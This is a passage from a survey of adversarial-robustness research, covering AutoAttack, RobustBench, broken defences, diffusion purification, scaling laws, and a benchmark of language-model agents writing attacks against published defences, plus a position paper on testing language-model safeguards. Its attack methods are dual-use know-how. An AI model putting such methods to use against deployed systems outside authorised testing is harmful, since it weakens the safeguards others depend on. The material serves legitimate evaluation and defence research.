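The table shows why one attack is not enough to test a defence. It gives the robust accuracy of five CIFAR-10 networks, each labelled with its defence's first author, at a perturbation budget of about 8/255.

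| Network | Reported | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry, 2017 | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Atzmon, 2019 | 43.17% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| Pang, 2020 | 31.40% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| Chan, 2020 | 15.50% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
| Xiao, 2020 | 52.40% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

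A tester who used only the cross-entropy loss would have rated Pang's network the most robust of the five, although it has no robustness. APGD with the DLR loss was the most dependable of the four attacks. On every deterministic network that Croce and Hein tested, it came within 12 percentage points of the best single attack, while each of the other three fell more than 50 points short at least once. On MNIST, though, Square Attack was usually the strongest.

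### What AutoAttack found

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from recent conference papers. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for eight. For the remaining network, the original evaluation used PGD with 180 restarts and gave a figure 0.03 points lower than AutoAttack's. AutoAttack also lowered all nine results for randomised defences, seven of them by more than 10 points.

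Several defences reported to beat adversarial training turned out to be much weaker than the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues. The most robust defences were variants of adversarial training, and the best of these used additional training images. On MNIST, the most robust network came from certified training. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, and the network's designers had proved a lower bound of 93.32%, so its true robust accuracy lies between those two figures.

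### RobustBench and its rules

Later in 2020, Croce and colleagues built the RobustBench leaderboard around this test. Two earlier attempts at a common record, both competitions at the NeurIPS conference, had fixed deadlines and so captured only the best defences of the day. Another, the website RobustML, collected claims but relied on volunteers to attack them, which they did too rarely. Researchers mostly tested new attacks on two well-known networks, those of Mądry and colleagues and TRADES, and some attacks may have overfitted to them.

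RobustBench admits a network only if it meets three conditions:

- Its gradients are generally not zero, which excludes networks that round their inputs.
- It gives the same answer every time. Otherwise it is unclear what robust accuracy means, because the same image may be right in one run and wrong in the next.
- It does not run an optimisation loop while classifying, as Defense-GAN does.

Croce and colleagues argued that defences outside these limits usually make attacks harder without making the network more robust, as seven of the nine tested in 2018 had done. They also acknowledged that the rules could bias the leaderboard by excluding defences such as randomized smoothing, which is backed by a proof. They chose to test some defences reliably rather than all of them unreliably, and promised to relax the rules if someone found a standard way to test the rest.

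Designers also have to publish a paper and hand over the trained network, so that the organisers can run AutoAttack themselves. The organisers mark an entry without the network as "unverified" and may remove it.

AutoAttack can overestimate the robustness of even a network that meets all three conditions. Square Attack lowered the robust accuracy of Xiao's network, in the last row of the table above, by more than 10 points after the gradient attacks had finished, a warning sign of gradient masking. When the organisers restarted Square Attack 30 times, robust accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points.

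In July 2026, Bunzel still described RobustBench as the most widely used benchmark of its kind. Researchers have meanwhile found attacks that improve on its standard test, AutoAttack. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) used an automatic search to build the kind of ensemble that Croce and Hein had assembled by hand. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of evaluation methods, cites an attack by Guo and colleagues that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences. It also cites work by Li and colleagues showing that TRADES can mask gradients under some training settings.

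A leaderboard figure also covers only one kind of change to the input. Talluri describes a 2023 benchmark by Dai and colleagues that tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. When the attacker could choose the most damaging attack for each model, accuracy fell below random guessing.

### Thirteen defences that had passed adaptive tests

By 2020 most designers had accepted that they needed to test their defences against adaptive attacks as well as standard ones. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Florian Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues estimate that the share of defence papers with adaptive tests rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They attacked thirteen recent defences from the three main machine-learning conferences and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one, although almost all had already been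 through an adaptive test. They contacted the teams behind the defences, and the twelve that replied all confirmed that the attacks worked.

Xiao's network uses the first defence, k-Winners-Take-All, which replaces the ReLU with a rule that keeps the largest outputs of each layer (here the top 10%) and sets the rest to zero. Suppose a layer has outputs of 0.90, 0.50, 0.49 and 0.10 and keeps the largest two. The next layer receives 0.90, 0.50, 0 and 0. If a tiny change to the image raises the third output to 0.51, the next layer receives 0.90, 0, 0.51 and 0 instead. With many such switches in every layer, the loss jumps so much that its gradient is useless, as the designers intended. They reported 50.0% robust accuracy with adversarial training and 13.1% without it.

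Tramèr and colleagues attacked it in three steps:

1. They ran PGD for 400 steps, where the designers had used at most 40. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance.
2. They plotted the margin along a random direction from a clean image. It stayed level, jumped, and stayed level again, all within changes of 0.1% of the pixel range. The gradient at a point described only the tiny plateau on which that point lay.
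3. They estimated the average slope of the loss over 20,000 random points around the image, and followed that. Averaging smooths out the jumps and leaves the overall trend.

After 100 steps, accuracy was 0% for the ordinary network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. With adversarial training alone, the same type of network keeps more than 40%, so the defence had removed robustness that the training would have provided. The designers had tried attacks transferred from a second copy of the network, which they considered the strongest black-box test. Tramèr and colleagues reply that two copies trained from different starting points can differ too much for transfer to work well.

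The second defence, from *The Odds are Odd* by Roth and colleagues, detects adversarial examples by adding noise to them. For each rival class i, it measures how much of the predicted class's lead disappears:

lost lead = [z_y(x) − z_i(x)] − average of [z_y(x + noise) − z_i(x + noise)], where y is the predicted class.

The detector rejects the image if the lead over any rival class drops too much. Suppose an ordinary photograph has a lead of 6 that shrinks to 5 under noise, a drop of 1. PGD keeps altering the image after the label has changed, so it might produce a lead of 30 that shrinks to 15, a drop of 15. An attack that makes the smallest possible change stops just past the decision boundary, with a lead of perhaps 0.1. Noise then returns the image to its true class and turns the lead into −5, a drop of 5.1. A detector with a threshold of 3 catches both attacks and accepts the photograph.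 The designers reported that their detector caught 71.4% of attacks at 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

An attacker therefore needs an image with an ordinary lead that also survives noise. Tramèr and colleagues got one by copying. They took an unaltered image x_t of another class and used PGD to bring the whole list of scores into line with it:

minimise ‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖₂².

If an altered cat picture has the same scores as a real dog picture, its top score also leads the others by the same amount. An attack that matched scores this way always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the altered images, or 10% in a version that used ten kinds of noise and more computation. Averaging the attack's objective over random noise made the scores match on noisy copies too. The detector then caught none of the altered images, although it still raised false alarms on ordinary ones. The detector's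 designers had also tried averaging over noise, but with the usual PGD loss, which still produced abnormally large leads.

One defence combined several networks through an error-correcting code, and its designers reported 57% robust accuracy. They noted that accuracy fell as the perturbation budget grew and took this as evidence against gradient masking. But accuracy was still nearly 40% at a budget of 0.5, which lets an attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey. The implementation took logarithms in a way that ruined the gradients. Removing that step and making a few refinements to the attack brought accuracy below 5%.

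The attackers wrote that the designers of one of the thirteen defences "seemed to have done everything right". The defence used adversarial training to train a separate detector for each class. The designers tested it with an attack that raised the score of whichever wrong class's detector scored highest, although an attacker needs to satisfy only the detector for the class that the network predicts. The attackers instead chose one wrong class at a time and attacked its detector, which lowered robust accuracy from 30% to 11% in one version of the defence and from 55% to 37% in another.

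Tramèr and colleagues used no new techniques, and their attacks were mostly simpler than those the defences' designers had tried. They concluded that "adaptive attacks cannot be automated". AutoAttack had been tested on four of the same defences, and it only partly broke two that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely.

### Defences that keep computing at test time

RobustBench's third rule excluded a growing group of defences that run an optimisation for each new image. Some "purify" the image before passing it to an ordinary network, and others adjust the network itself. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, attacked nine of them on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, or 2/255 for Chen's defence. The last column gives the underlying network's robust accuracy without the defence.

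| Defence | Adapts | Computing time | Reported | Re-tested | Network alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang, 2021 | Network | 2× | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Chen, 2021 | Network | 59× | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Wu, 2021 | Image | 46× | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Alfarra, 2022 | Image | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Shi, 2020 | Image | 518× | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Qian, 2021 | Image | 4× | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
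| Hwang, 2021 | Image | 40× | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Mao, 2021 | Image | 407× | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Yoon, 2021 | Image | 176× | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% |

None of the five defences built on an already robust network improved it, and four made it slightly worse. Only Yoon's defence showed a large gain over the network alone, but its 33.7% is still well below what plain adversarial training achieves without extra computation.

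Kang's result shows how a strong attack can be used in a misleading test. The defence adds a layer to a TRADES network, and its designers tested it on adversarial examples that AutoAttack had made for the TRADES network alone. AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails, and it fails on more than half of the images for a network as robust as TRADES, so most of the "attacked" images were clean. The rest were weak because AutoAttack stops as soon as the label changes. When Croce and colleagues instead used APGD to push the loss as high as possible on every image, the defence's apparent gain of four points became a small drop.

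They still considered test-time adaptation promising, and published recommendations for testing it.

### Diffusion purification

DiffPure, a stronger kind of purification by Nie and colleagues, appeared in the same year. It adds noise to the image to drown out the attacker's changes, removes the noise with a diffusion model in many small steps, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. Unlike denoised smoothing, DiffPure provides no certificate, so researchers can only measure its robustness by attacking it.

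According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), the DiffPure paper reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. This was higher than any figure on the 2021 RobustBench leaderboard, and the classifier needed no adversarial training. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) questioned such results because the attacks used in the evaluations had been designed for adversarially trained networks and might not be the strongest against purification.

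DiffPure is difficult to attack because the image passes through the diffusion model dozens of times and because purification is random. Computing an exact gradient normally means keeping the intermediate results of every pass in memory. The original tests used an approximate gradient instead. *ADBM* (2024) saved memory by storing only some of the intermediate results and recomputing the others when needed, and handled the randomness by averaging over many runs, as in EOT. Under a PGD attack built this way, DiffPure's robust accuracy was between 41.02% and 45.83%, depending on how many steps it took and how it removed the noise. This is about the same as the robust accuracy of the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues, although DiffPure's clean accuracy is somewhat higher in most versions.

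Talluri reports that Kassis and colleagues (2025) later found errors in how earlier tests computed gradients through the diffusion steps. With correct gradients and enough random runs, the method's robustness collapsed, even when the defence took a majority vote over several purified copies. Another team independently confirmed this with a tool called DiffHammer. The certificates from denoised smoothing are unaffected because they do not depend on any attack having failed.

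### Can an AI agent break a defence?

When Tramèr and colleagues ruled out automating adaptive attacks, no program could read a paper, study its code and write an attack tailored to the defence. Language-model agents can now attempt all of this. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for the task. It is easy to score because anyone can check whether the resulting images fool the defence.

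They began with 612,495 preprints from the previous ten years. A naive Bayes classifier picked out about 10,000 that might concern adversarial examples, and the language model GPT-4o narrowed these to 1,652 that might propose defences. They then selected by hand 211 that had public code and differed enough from one another. Most of this code did not run even after several hours of work, usually because it needed outdated software or lacked instructions. This left 51 working implementations from 46 papers. For comparison, they added 24 defences from a Google self-study course, which had rewritten published defences to be short and easy to analyse.

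An agent receives the defence's code, a working way to run it, and 1,000 images to alter within the usual perturbation budget. It may also receive the paper, though this did not help in early trials. The defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images falls below half its clean accuracy. General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences, so Carlini and colleagues built an agent that works in four stages. It first gets the defence to run on an image, then makes it differentiable, tries FGSM, and finally extends this to an iterative attack.

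| Model | Teaching versions broken | Real implementations broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% (18 of 24) | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% (13 of 24) | 21% (11 of 51) |

The 13% is approximate because the paper gives the count as six in one place and nine in another. With either count, the agent that did well on the teaching versions failed on most of the real code.

Much of the difficulty was ordinary programming. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences to run in the required form, made 22 of them differentiable, and carried out a successful FGSM attack on 13 and an iterative attack on 11. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of the TensorFlow software library, because the models kept calling functions that did not exist in that version. Some failures, though, came from gradient masking. In one case the agent replaced a step that had no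 gradient with one it invented, the sum of the input pixels, which is unrelated to where the adversarial examples are.

These scores are for models from early 2025 and are a poor guide to what agents can do now. Obstacles such as old libraries and undocumented code stopped most attacks, and coding agents have since become much better at handling them. For example, two developers using Claude Code built the verifier that came second in the 2026 verification competition. However, the benchmark may overstate an agent's skill as an attacker, because attacks without gradients can break some of the defences. Its creators also warn that a successful attack on their copy of a defence is not a definitive break of the original.

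### Why defences kept failing

Carlini and colleagues counted more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis had shown to be ineffective by 2025. Weak testing by the designers explains much of this. AutoAttack lowered nearly every published robustness figure without being adjusted for the defence, so many designers had not run even a good standard attack. Tramèr and colleagues needed more effort to break defences, but they also blamed poor testing, because the tools they used were already well known. They found that designers often reused an adaptive attack from an earlier paper without tailoring it to their own defence. Complicated defences were also harder to test, because each added part can make an attack fail for reasons unrelated to robustness.

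Publication incentives probably contribute. Designers can publish a defence if their own attacks fail to break it, but have to start again if an attack succeeds. Carlini and colleagues add that researchers do not usually regard breaking a single defence as a contribution, so attack papers tend to break eight or more at once. Their search found up to 1,652 defence papers, only a small fraction of which can have faced a determined outside attacker. When Croce and Hein asked for networks to test, several authors did not reply or could not supply them. This evidence is indirect, because it shows that few people check defences but not that designers would have tested theirs harder under different incentives.

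Attackers also move last, since the adaptive attacks that Athalye and colleagues call for come after the defence is complete, so the designer has to withstand attacks that nobody has thought of yet. Tramèr and colleagues state this as an informal "no-free-lunch" theorem: for any attack, someone can build a defence that stops it and is still not robust. Passing a fixed list of attacks therefore never proves robustness. But moving last helps an attacker only if the defence has a weakness to find, so it explains why weak defences get exposed but not why most defences were weak. Attackers have had since 2017 to break adversarial training, for example, and stronger attacks have lowered the scores of the original networks only slightly.

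The remaining explanation for the continued breaks is that the problem is hard. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that even the defences that survived, such as adversarial training and randomized smoothing, have serious limits. If real gains are rare and come with major drawbacks, a new defence that reports a large gain with few drawbacks is more likely to have been tested badly than to work. The large gains reported for k-Winners-Take-All and DiffPure both fit this pattern.

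### Problems that are harder to measure

Javier Rando, Jie Zhang, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr argue in *Position* that the field's newer problems will be harder than image robustness, which remains unsolved after a decade of work despite having an agreed budget, a clear definition of failure and a test set. Research on language models has no formal definition of a harmful answer and no natural limit on what an attacker may write. Because text is made of discrete symbols, gradients are much less useful for finding the worst case, and skilled people still outperformed automatic searches when the paper was written. Researchers often use another language model to judge the results, and it can be wrong. Companies also change their models without notice, so nobody can repeat the test. As with images, later work has already found the first evaluations of several language-model defences too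 optimistic.

Rando and colleagues discuss several objections. One is that the field has moved from toy problems to real ones, which are inevitably messier. Another is that preventing a behaviour altogether might be easier than classifying every image correctly, since the right answer no longer depends on the input. A third is that newer models are demonstrably harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true of typical attacks, but they see little improvement against the strongest ones and argue that nobody can measure progress without reliable tests. They recommend that papers say whether they aim to expose a real security problem or to advance scientific understanding. For the second aim, they recommend working on narrow problems with formal definitions, like those that norm budgets provided for images.

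## Scaling data, models and compute, 2019–2026

Scores on one narrow problem, classifying CIFAR-10 images under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, have kept rising. The 2019 TRADES network reached 53.08% accuracy under AutoAttack, and by 2025 the best network had reached almost 75%. Most record-setting networks still used the TRADES loss. The gains came mainly from more training images, better synthetic images, larger networks and longer training.

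### From unlabelled photographs to synthetic images

Schmidt and colleagues argued in 2018 that robustness needs more data than ordinary accuracy does. Yair Carmon and colleagues acted on this in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) by adding 500,000 unlabelled photographs from a large web collection to the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, after labelling them with an ordinary classifier. Robust accuracy rose to 59.53%.

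Sven Gowal and colleagues (2020) then combined extra photographs with a much larger network. On RobustBench, their WideResNet-70-16, a convolutional network with 70 layers and 16 times the basic width, reached 57.14% robust accuracy when trained on CIFAR-10 alone. Adding the photographs raised that to 65.87%, a gain of almost nine points. The smaller WideResNet-28-10, also trained with the photographs, reached 62.76%, about three points less than the larger network.

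In 2021 the same group replaced the photographs with synthetic images. Sylvestre-Alvise Rebuffi and colleagues used one million. Gowal and colleagues used 100 million, and the WideResNet-70-16 reached 66.10%, about the same as with real photographs. RobustBench does not count these synthetic images as extra data, because the generator was trained only on CIFAR-10's training set.

Image quality mattered at least as much as quantity. The WideResNet-28-10 reached 60.73% with Rebuffi and colleagues' million images and 63.38% with Gowal and colleagues' 100 million. In 2023 Zekai Wang and colleagues reached 67.31% with only 20 million images from a newer diffusion model. Other training settings changed too, so the images may not account for the whole gain. ShengYun Peng and colleagues improved slightly on this result that year by redesigning the network, and in 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues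 used a scaling law to choose the sizes of the network and the dataset.

| Network's first author | Added images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon, 2019 | Photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| Gowal, 2020 | Photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Rebuffi, 2021 | Photographs | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| Gowal, 2021 | 100 million synthetic | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| Wang, 2023 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |
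| Peng, 2023 | 50 million synthetic | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| Bartoldson, 2024 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

### A disputed record

MeanSparse, also from 2024, adds a step next to each activation function in a trained network. The step replaces a feature's value with that feature's average whenever the two are close. If a feature averages 2.0 and the threshold is 0.3, a value of 2.2 becomes 2.0 and a value of 2.5 stays the same. The designers expected this to remove small adversarial changes with little loss of clean accuracy. With MeanSparse added, Bartoldson and colleagues' best network scored 75.28% under AutoAttack.

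The new step is flat around the average, so it shatters gradients. The BPDA technique of Athalye and colleagues works here too. The table compares RobustBench's figures for three networks with and without MeanSparse.

| Original network | Without MeanSparse | With it, AutoAttack | With it, APGD and BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Peng, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
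| Wang, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

All three networks were slightly more robust without MeanSparse. RobustBench ranks entries by their accuracy under the best known attack, so it places MeanSparse second on CIFAR-10, behind Bartoldson and colleagues' network. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also ranks that network first. Bunzel still called MeanSparse the most robust model in July 2026, because Bunzel's comparison uses only AutoAttack scores.

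### Vision transformers on small images

A vision transformer achieved a higher score that does not depend on such a step. These networks had done poorly on CIFAR-10, where the best one from *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) scored 57.58%. Wu, Song and colleagues attributed these poor results to overfitting in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), and trained standard transformers on the synthetic images from Wang's 2023 work. In the table, one pass means 50,000 images.

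| Network | Passes | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/2 | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| ViT-L/2, larger | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| ViT-B/2 | 6,000 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| ViT-L/2, larger | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

The synthetic images were essential. In a shorter test with the smaller network, training on CIFAR-10 alone gave 77.16% clean accuracy and 56.85% robust accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack. Training on a mixture with 90% synthetic images raised these to 94.40% and 73.77%. The optimiser also mattered, as the same transformer reached only 75.06% clean accuracy with stochastic gradient descent, the usual choice for WideResNets.

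RobustBench does not list the 74.97% network, but that network has a better claim to the record than MeanSparse. It is an ordinary transformer with no added step that would mask gradients, and AutoAttack tests such models well.

### A scaling law for adversarial training

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of data. Researchers had used such laws to plan language models. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues fitted one to adversarial training and added a term for the quality of the images. They measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. A lower FID is better, and 0 means the statistics match exactly.

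With their fitted numbers put in, the main version of the law is

L = 6.69/N^0.24 + B′/D^0.23 + E′, where

B′ = 9.89·(1 + FID)^−0.28 and E′ = 0.48·(1 + FID)^0.16.

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training images, and L the TRADES loss on attacked test images. The first term is the loss due to the network's limited size, and doubling N cuts this term by about 15%. The second is the loss due to limited data. The third, E′, remains however large the network and the dataset become. Lower-quality images raise E′. They also lower B′, so adding more of them reduces the loss by less.

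Bartoldson and colleagues' best network has 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million images, counting repeats, with an FID of about 1.65. The three terms are then 0.059, 0.075 and 0.561, and the loss is 0.695. About four fifths of it is the floor. A second fitted formula converts the loss into accuracy:

accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496·L.

This gives 73.7% under a 40-step PGD attack. AutoAttack usually gives a figure about a point lower, so the law slightly underpredicts the network's AutoAttack score of 73.71%.

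### How they fitted it

The team trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on synthetic images from seven generator settings with FIDs from 35.54 down to 1.65. Each run used 5 million to 100 million images and showed the network almost every image only once, so that D counted new images rather than repeats.

They fitted the law in two stages. First they used the runs on the best images to find the five parameters that do not involve image quality. Then they held these fixed and used three other sets of images to find the two exponents on 1 + FID. The law predicted the losses well on two further sets that were not used in the fit.

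The team left out networks with fewer than 100 million parameters trained on more than 10 million high-quality images, because small networks did worse there than the law predicts. Including those runs changed the numbers only a little. The law also failed on the lowest-quality images, so the team fitted a more complicated formula that handles all seven sets. A third approach traced the lowest loss that any run reached at each level of compute.

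### Earlier networks were too large

Bartoldson and colleagues measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions or multiplications. Adversarial training takes about nine times as many per image as ordinary training, because it needs the equivalent of 27 forward passes through the network instead of about three. The ten PGD steps account for 20 of the 27, the clean image for one, and the TRADES loss and its gradient for six. For these WideResNets, a whole run takes about 7,822·N·D operations.

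For a fixed amount of compute C, a larger network therefore means fewer images. The law gives the best division:

N is proportional to C^0.49, and D to C^0.51.

With ten times the compute, both the network and the dataset should grow about threefold. When the images are poor, the network should grow faster than the dataset, because more images of that kind add little. For the worst set, the simplest of the three approaches gave exponents of 0.73 for the network and 0.27 for the data.

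All three approaches imply that Wang's 2023 network, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the compute used to train it. To test this, Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of compute to train a network with 79 million parameters on more than three times as many images. It scored 71.59%, against 70.69% for the larger network. A network half the best size needs only about 10% more training compute to reach the same loss, and it takes less compute to run.

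Training the 73.71% network took much more compute, over 10²¹ operations. The team trained it, like most of its final networks, on one real CIFAR-10 image for every seven synthetic ones. Another network, trained only on synthetic images, reached 71.7%, so real images are not essential.

### The predicted ceiling

If N and D grow without limit, only E′ remains. For perfect synthetic images (an FID of 0), E′ is 0.48, which the second formula converts to an accuracy of 89.8%. The accuracy limit is about 84% for the best images the team had and about 70% for images with an FID of 14.26. Networks trained on better images have already exceeded 70%.

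Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that scaling would not raise accuracy on this benchmark much above 90%. In their small human study, people also scored about 90% on the attacked images. They estimate that reaching 90% would take about 10³⁰ operations even with unlimited perfect data, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best graphics processors of 2024.

There is some reason to trust the law for short extrapolations. It predicted results on unseen image sets and led to a new record with a network slightly larger than any used in the fit. It also implies that ten times the compute of the record run would add roughly two and a half points, a forecast researchers could test.

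The estimate of 10³⁰ operations is far less certain. It is about 700 million times the compute of the record run. Under the scaling law, the best use of that compute is a network with about 3 trillion parameters trained on 45 trillion images, but the law was fitted to runs with at most 316 million parameters and 100 million images. Accuracy also rises very slowly with compute at that scale. By the same formulas, 88% accuracy takes about 10²⁸ operations and 89% about 10³¹, so an error of one point in the ceiling changes the estimate a thousandfold. Including the excluded runs in the fit lowers the ceiling by 0.7 points.

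The ceiling depends partly on the choice of formula. Two of the three approaches include a constant floor on the loss, and the third assumes a power law without one. For one of the better image sets, the table gives the loss each approach predicts at 10²⁵ operations and the resulting accuracy.

| Approach | Loss at 10²⁵ operations | Accuracy | Lowest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law without a floor | 0.50 | 88% | No limit |
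| Main law | 0.61 | 80% | 0.56 |
| More complicated formula | 0.63 | 79% | 0.55 |

The first approach predicts a lower loss at 10²⁵ operations than the other two allow at any compute budget. All three fit the existing runs reasonably well, so those runs don't show whether the loss has a floor at 0.56. The conversion from loss to accuracy adds more uncertainty. It uses a straight line that would give 126% accuracy at zero loss, so the true relationship must bend at some point that nobody has measured.

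The scaling law also does not predict how other designs would perform. Wu and colleagues' smaller transformer needs 21.85 billion operations for each forward pass, compared with 38.81 billion for Wang's WideResNet-70-16, and it scored 0.6 points higher after the same number of passes through the data. A better design or training method would change the fitted numbers, and a small change in the exponents would change the compute needed for 90% accuracy by many orders of magnitude. It is reasonable to conclude that enlarging WideResNets is a slow and compute-intensive way to gain robustness, but the figure of 10³⁰ should not be read as the compute that any solution would require.

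Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about slow returns a few months earlier, in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023). They trained models of different sizes and found that robustness grew less with size than performance does in ordinary training. They also asked whether the gains justified the environmental impact. Bartoldson and colleagues point out that this smaller study did not model image quality. When a scaling law is fitted to only one set of images, a limit that comes partly from the images will look like a limit of scaling.

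Both studies increase the defender's compute but keep the attack fixed. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) argues that this limits what the experiments can show, since many attacks also improve with more compute. The objection is stronger for language models, where attacks are still improving quickly, than for adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks.

### Why smooth networks may need many parameters

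Mądry and colleagues had noticed in 2017 that small networks could not learn from PGD examples at all. Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke (2021) offered a theoretical reason for needing large ones in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*. Suppose there are n training examples with d input values each, and the labels contain some noise that nobody could predict from the inputs. Bubeck and Sellke proved that if a model with p parameters fits the training labels more closely than the noise should allow, its Lipschitz constant L has to be at least about

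√(nd/p),

leaving aside constant and logarithmic factors. Fitting n labels takes only about n parameters, but fitting them with a smooth function takes about nd.

CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 training images of d = 3,072 values each, so nd is about 154 million. The bound on L falls from about 55 with 50,000 parameters to about 3 with 15 million and 1 with 154 million. Because the bound's constants are unknown, only the ratios between these values are meaningful.

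The proof compares the number of functions a model can represent with the chance that any one of them fits noisy labels. In high dimensions, a smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all typical inputs. If inputs of dimension d are scaled to a length of about 1, a function with Lipschitz constant L departs from its average by a fixed amount on a random input with probability roughly e^(−d/L²). To fit noisy labels, the function must depart from its average toward the label on a large share of the n examples, which has probability roughly e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent only about e^p noticeably different functions, so one of them is likely to fit the labels only if p is at least nd/L², which rearranges to the bound.

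The proof requires that the inputs have this concentration property (isoperimetry), as Gaussian data do. Photographs do not obviously have it, and they have far fewer independent ways of varying than pixel values. The relevant d may therefore be much smaller than 3,072, in which case fewer parameters would be needed.

The theorem gives only a necessary condition for a smooth fit, so a large network can still be fragile. On RobustBench, a WideResNet-28-10 with standard training has 0.0% robust accuracy, while Wang's network with the same architecture has 67.31%. A network that fits the training images smoothly can also misclassify new ones.

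The result is compatible with Bartoldson and colleagues' finding that earlier networks were too large, because the two address different questions. Bubeck and Sellke ask how large a model must be to memorise a fixed set of noisy labels smoothly, while Bartoldson and colleagues ask how to divide a fixed amount of compute. Bartoldson and colleagues train on most images only once or twice, and their networks do not have to memorise them. For 300 million images, nd is about 2,500 times the number of parameters in their best network, which is still the most robust on the leaderboard.

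### ImageNet and web-scale training

On ImageNet, larger models and datasets have brought bigger gains. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) reported 38.61% accuracy under AutoAttack for the Swin-B transformer, which it presented as the record. *A Light Recipe* found that robust transformers needed different training settings from ordinary ones, including weaker distortion of the training images, a perturbation budget that starts small and grows, and a stronger penalty on large weights. Larger networks then raised the record to about 59.6%.

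Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, raised robust accuracy on ImageNet to 71.0% with a method called AdvXL. Their largest model is a transformer with one billion parameters, about five times as many as earlier adversarially trained networks, and they trained it on more than a billion web images.

Training a model of that size with the usual recipe would have cost too much, so AdvXL splits the work into two stages:

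1. Train for a long time on images shrunk to 112 by 112 pixels, with a single PGD step per image.
2. Train briefly on images of 224 by 224 pixels, with three PGD steps.

The team tested each saving on a smaller transformer, measuring robust accuracy with a 20-step PGD attack. Shrinking the images in the first stage cut the compute by three quarters and lowered robust accuracy only from 54.5% to 52.5%. Using one PGD step there instead of three halved the remaining compute and did not change robustness. Without the second stage, robust accuracy was only 39.3%.

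Web images come with captions instead of class labels. AdvXL therefore uses a text encoder from CLIP, a system trained to match pictures with their descriptions, to turn each caption into a list of numbers. The image network learns to produce a similar list for the matching picture. During training, the attack might change a picture of a dog so that its list moves away from the one for its caption, "a dog on a beach". Training then adjusts the image network, but not the text encoder, to bring the two lists back together.

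Although the model was trained only against ℓ∞ attacks, it also beat earlier ℓ∞-trained models by 14.2 points under ℓ2 attacks and by 12.9 points under ℓ1 attacks, which limit the sum of all the changes. This suggests that the extra scale improved robustness beyond the type of attack used in training.

AdvXL's 71.0% on ImageNet is not comparable with the CIFAR-10 record because the ImageNet perturbation budget is half as large. It also does not contradict the scaling law of Bartoldson and colleagues, which covers only WideResNets on CIFAR-10. They say transformers on ImageNet still need testing. AdvXL changed the model, the data and the training schedule together, so its 11.4-point gain does not show how much another tenfold increase in scale would improve robustness.

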